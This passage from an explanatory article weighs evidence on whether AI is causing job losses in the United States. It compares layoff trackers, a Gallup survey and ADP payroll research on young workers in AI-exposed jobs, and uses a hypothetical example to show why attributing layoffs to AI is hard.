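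Gallup's result is closer to Challenger's than their percentages make it seem. James and Pendell cite official statistics showing 1.9 million layoffs and discharges in the United States in March 2026. Challenger's 60,620 announced cuts for that month equal about 3% of that total, and its 15,341 AI cuts about 0.8%. Most people who lose their jobs work for employers such as shops, restaurants and building firms, whose layoffs never reach the news. Employers can therefore announce large AI-related cuts while only a tiny share of workers blame AI.

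James and Pendell found a stronger connection between AI use and who lost their job. Technology workers who used AI less than monthly were three times as likely to have been laid off as those who used it at least monthly. Employers may prefer to keep people who use AI, or those people may already have held safer jobs. If employers do prefer AI users, AI affects which employees a company lays off even when it doesn't affect how many.

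### Payroll records

Payroll records don't depend on anyone's explanation of why a job disappeared. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, to track a fixed group of employers with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers from January 2021 to June 2026.

They sorted occupations into five groups by their exposure to AI, meaning how much a language model could help with or take over their tasks. Software development and customer service are among the exposed occupations. They then compared employment in the groups since November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

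Employment in the whole sample grew by about 6%, and in the most exposed occupations by about 4%. The economists concluded that there was no widespread displacement of workers by AI. But the picture was different for people aged 22 to 25. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Compared with where it would have been if it had grown at the same rate, employment in the exposed jobs stood at

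0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81,

which is a shortfall of 19%. By the same measure the shortfall was 15% in July 2025, so it grew over the following year. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

The timing and pattern give some reason to suspect AI. The decline is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use the chatbot Claude to automate tasks, not in those where they mostly use it to support their own work. It also remains when the economists exclude technology companies, so over-hiring by companies like Block and Amazon cannot fully explain it.

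Other evidence weakens the case. Young people in the most exposed jobs are more likely to have degrees, and graduates may be struggling for reasons unrelated to AI. In a separate comparison of the most and least exposed groups, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a gap of 18 percentage points, which fell to 9 when they adjusted for education. When they also adjusted for interest rates and remote work, the gap was 8 points, small enough to be due to chance. But adjusting for education may remove some of AI's effect, since AI may be hurting graduates because it does the kind of work they trained for.

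Exposed and less exposed occupations were also diverging before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) examined an earlier version of the research, which reported a 16% relative decline, and called the diagnosis that AI was to blame "flawed". The dispute continued in June, when Fortune (2026) reported that critics had objected as soon as the first version appeared. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that the exposed jobs had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022 and later fell below it.

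*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) of the new version of their paper, presents the patterns as descriptive, not as estimates of AI's effect. It also acknowledges that the gap is larger in their sample than in national surveys. A policy brief from Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR, reports similar findings by other researchers in the United States and Britain, so the weakness in hiring is probably real even though its cause is uncertain.

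Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour market data company Lightcast, reached much the same view of the wider economy. Asked about claims that AI was replacing workers in large numbers, she told Human Resources Director, "we are not seeing that in the labor data."

### Whether the job would have gone without AI

AI caused a job loss only if the job would still exist had there been no AI. Employers' statements, workers' beliefs and payroll trends are all indirect evidence of whether that is true. People can sincerely blame AI for a loss that would have happened anyway, or fail to connect AI with a loss it did cause.

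In a hypothetical example, one company announces 500 layoffs and blames AI, but falling sales would have forced it to lay off 300 people anyway. A second company lays off 400 people and calls it a restructuring, but it would have laid off only 250 if software had not taken over some of the work. A third lays off nobody. It normally hires 120 people a year to replace those who leave, but this year it hires 20 because AI does the work the other 100 would have done.

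| Company | Layoffs | Layoffs without AI | Jobs lost because of AI | Counted as AI layoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 500 | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Second | 400 | 250 | 150 | 0 |
| Third | 0 | 0 | 100, through hiring | 0 |
| Total | 900 | 550 | 450 | 500 |

A compiler who follows the companies' statements would overstate AI's share of layoffs, attributing 500 of the 900 (56%) to AI when it caused 350 (39%). The 500 is close to the 450 jobs that AI removed in total, but only because the errors happen to offset one another. With other numbers, the count could be too high or too low by any amount.

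Nobody can observe how many layoffs would have happened without AI. One approach is to compare companies that adopt AI with similar companies that don't. If sales fell equally at both, the extra layoffs at the adopters might be due to AI. But companies do not adopt AI at random. A badly run company may buy AI tools because it already needs to cut costs, and a fast-growing one may buy them because it can't hire quickly enough. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn about this problem in such studies, and about companies that change their hiring before adopting AI.

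Whether a layoff counts as an AI layoff also depends on what "without AI" means. If Oracle's own staff had no AI tools but its customers still wanted data centres, Oracle would still have needed cash and might have cut many of the same jobs. If AI did not exist anywhere, Oracle would not have had its OpenAI contract or the equipment bill. The layoffs that funded the building work are AI layoffs only in the second case. But in that case Oracle would also have lacked the AI business that employs some of its remaining staff, so a full comparison would have to subtract the jobs that AI created.

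Whether AI caused a layoff can also depend on the period considered. Suppose a company would have closed an office in 2028, but AI allows it to do so in 2026. AI caused the layoffs in 2026, but the same people would have lost their jobs by the end of 2028 anyway. Critics who attribute layoffs to over-hiring and executives who attribute them to AI may sometimes both be right, because a company can keep surplus staff for years until AI gives it the confidence or the excuse to let them go.

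### Jobs that nobody was hired for

The third company in the example removes 100 jobs without dismissing anyone. No WARN notice, tracker or press report would record it, and nobody would report a layoff to Gallup. It affects the applicants who would have got those jobs, most of whom will never know.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap among young workers arose mainly because hiring became weaker for young people in jobs exposed to AI than for those in other jobs. Since 2022, the rate at which young people leave their jobs has fallen at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. If employers had been pushing out young staff in exposed jobs, that rate should have risen there or fallen less. AI may still be causing some layoffs. The economists cite research by Hyman and others that found tentative signs of higher layoff rates among exposed graduates in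 California.

The numbers in the payroll sample are large enough to matter. Take a workforce of 4 million, which is within the range the economists give. Fewer than 10% were aged 22 to 25, and about 57% of that age group worked in the two most exposed groups of occupations. The gap between a fall of 11% and growth of 10% is 21 percentage points, so the missing jobs number at most about

4,000,000 × 0.10 × 0.57 × 0.21 ≈ 48,000.

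That is more than RationalFX's 37,638, even though the sample covers only part of the American workforce. The jobs disappeared over three and a half years, while RationalFX's count covers three months, and AI may explain only some of the loss. But even if AI explains half, these employers alone lost about 24,000 entry-level jobs to it, and hardly any of those would appear in a count of layoffs.

Some employers announce that they will not fill open jobs, as Meta did in April 2026 with 6,000 positions. TradingPlatforms left those positions out of its AI count. Challenger's figures can include such positions, but only if the employer announces them, so they don't reflect the decline when a company simply advertises fewer jobs each year.
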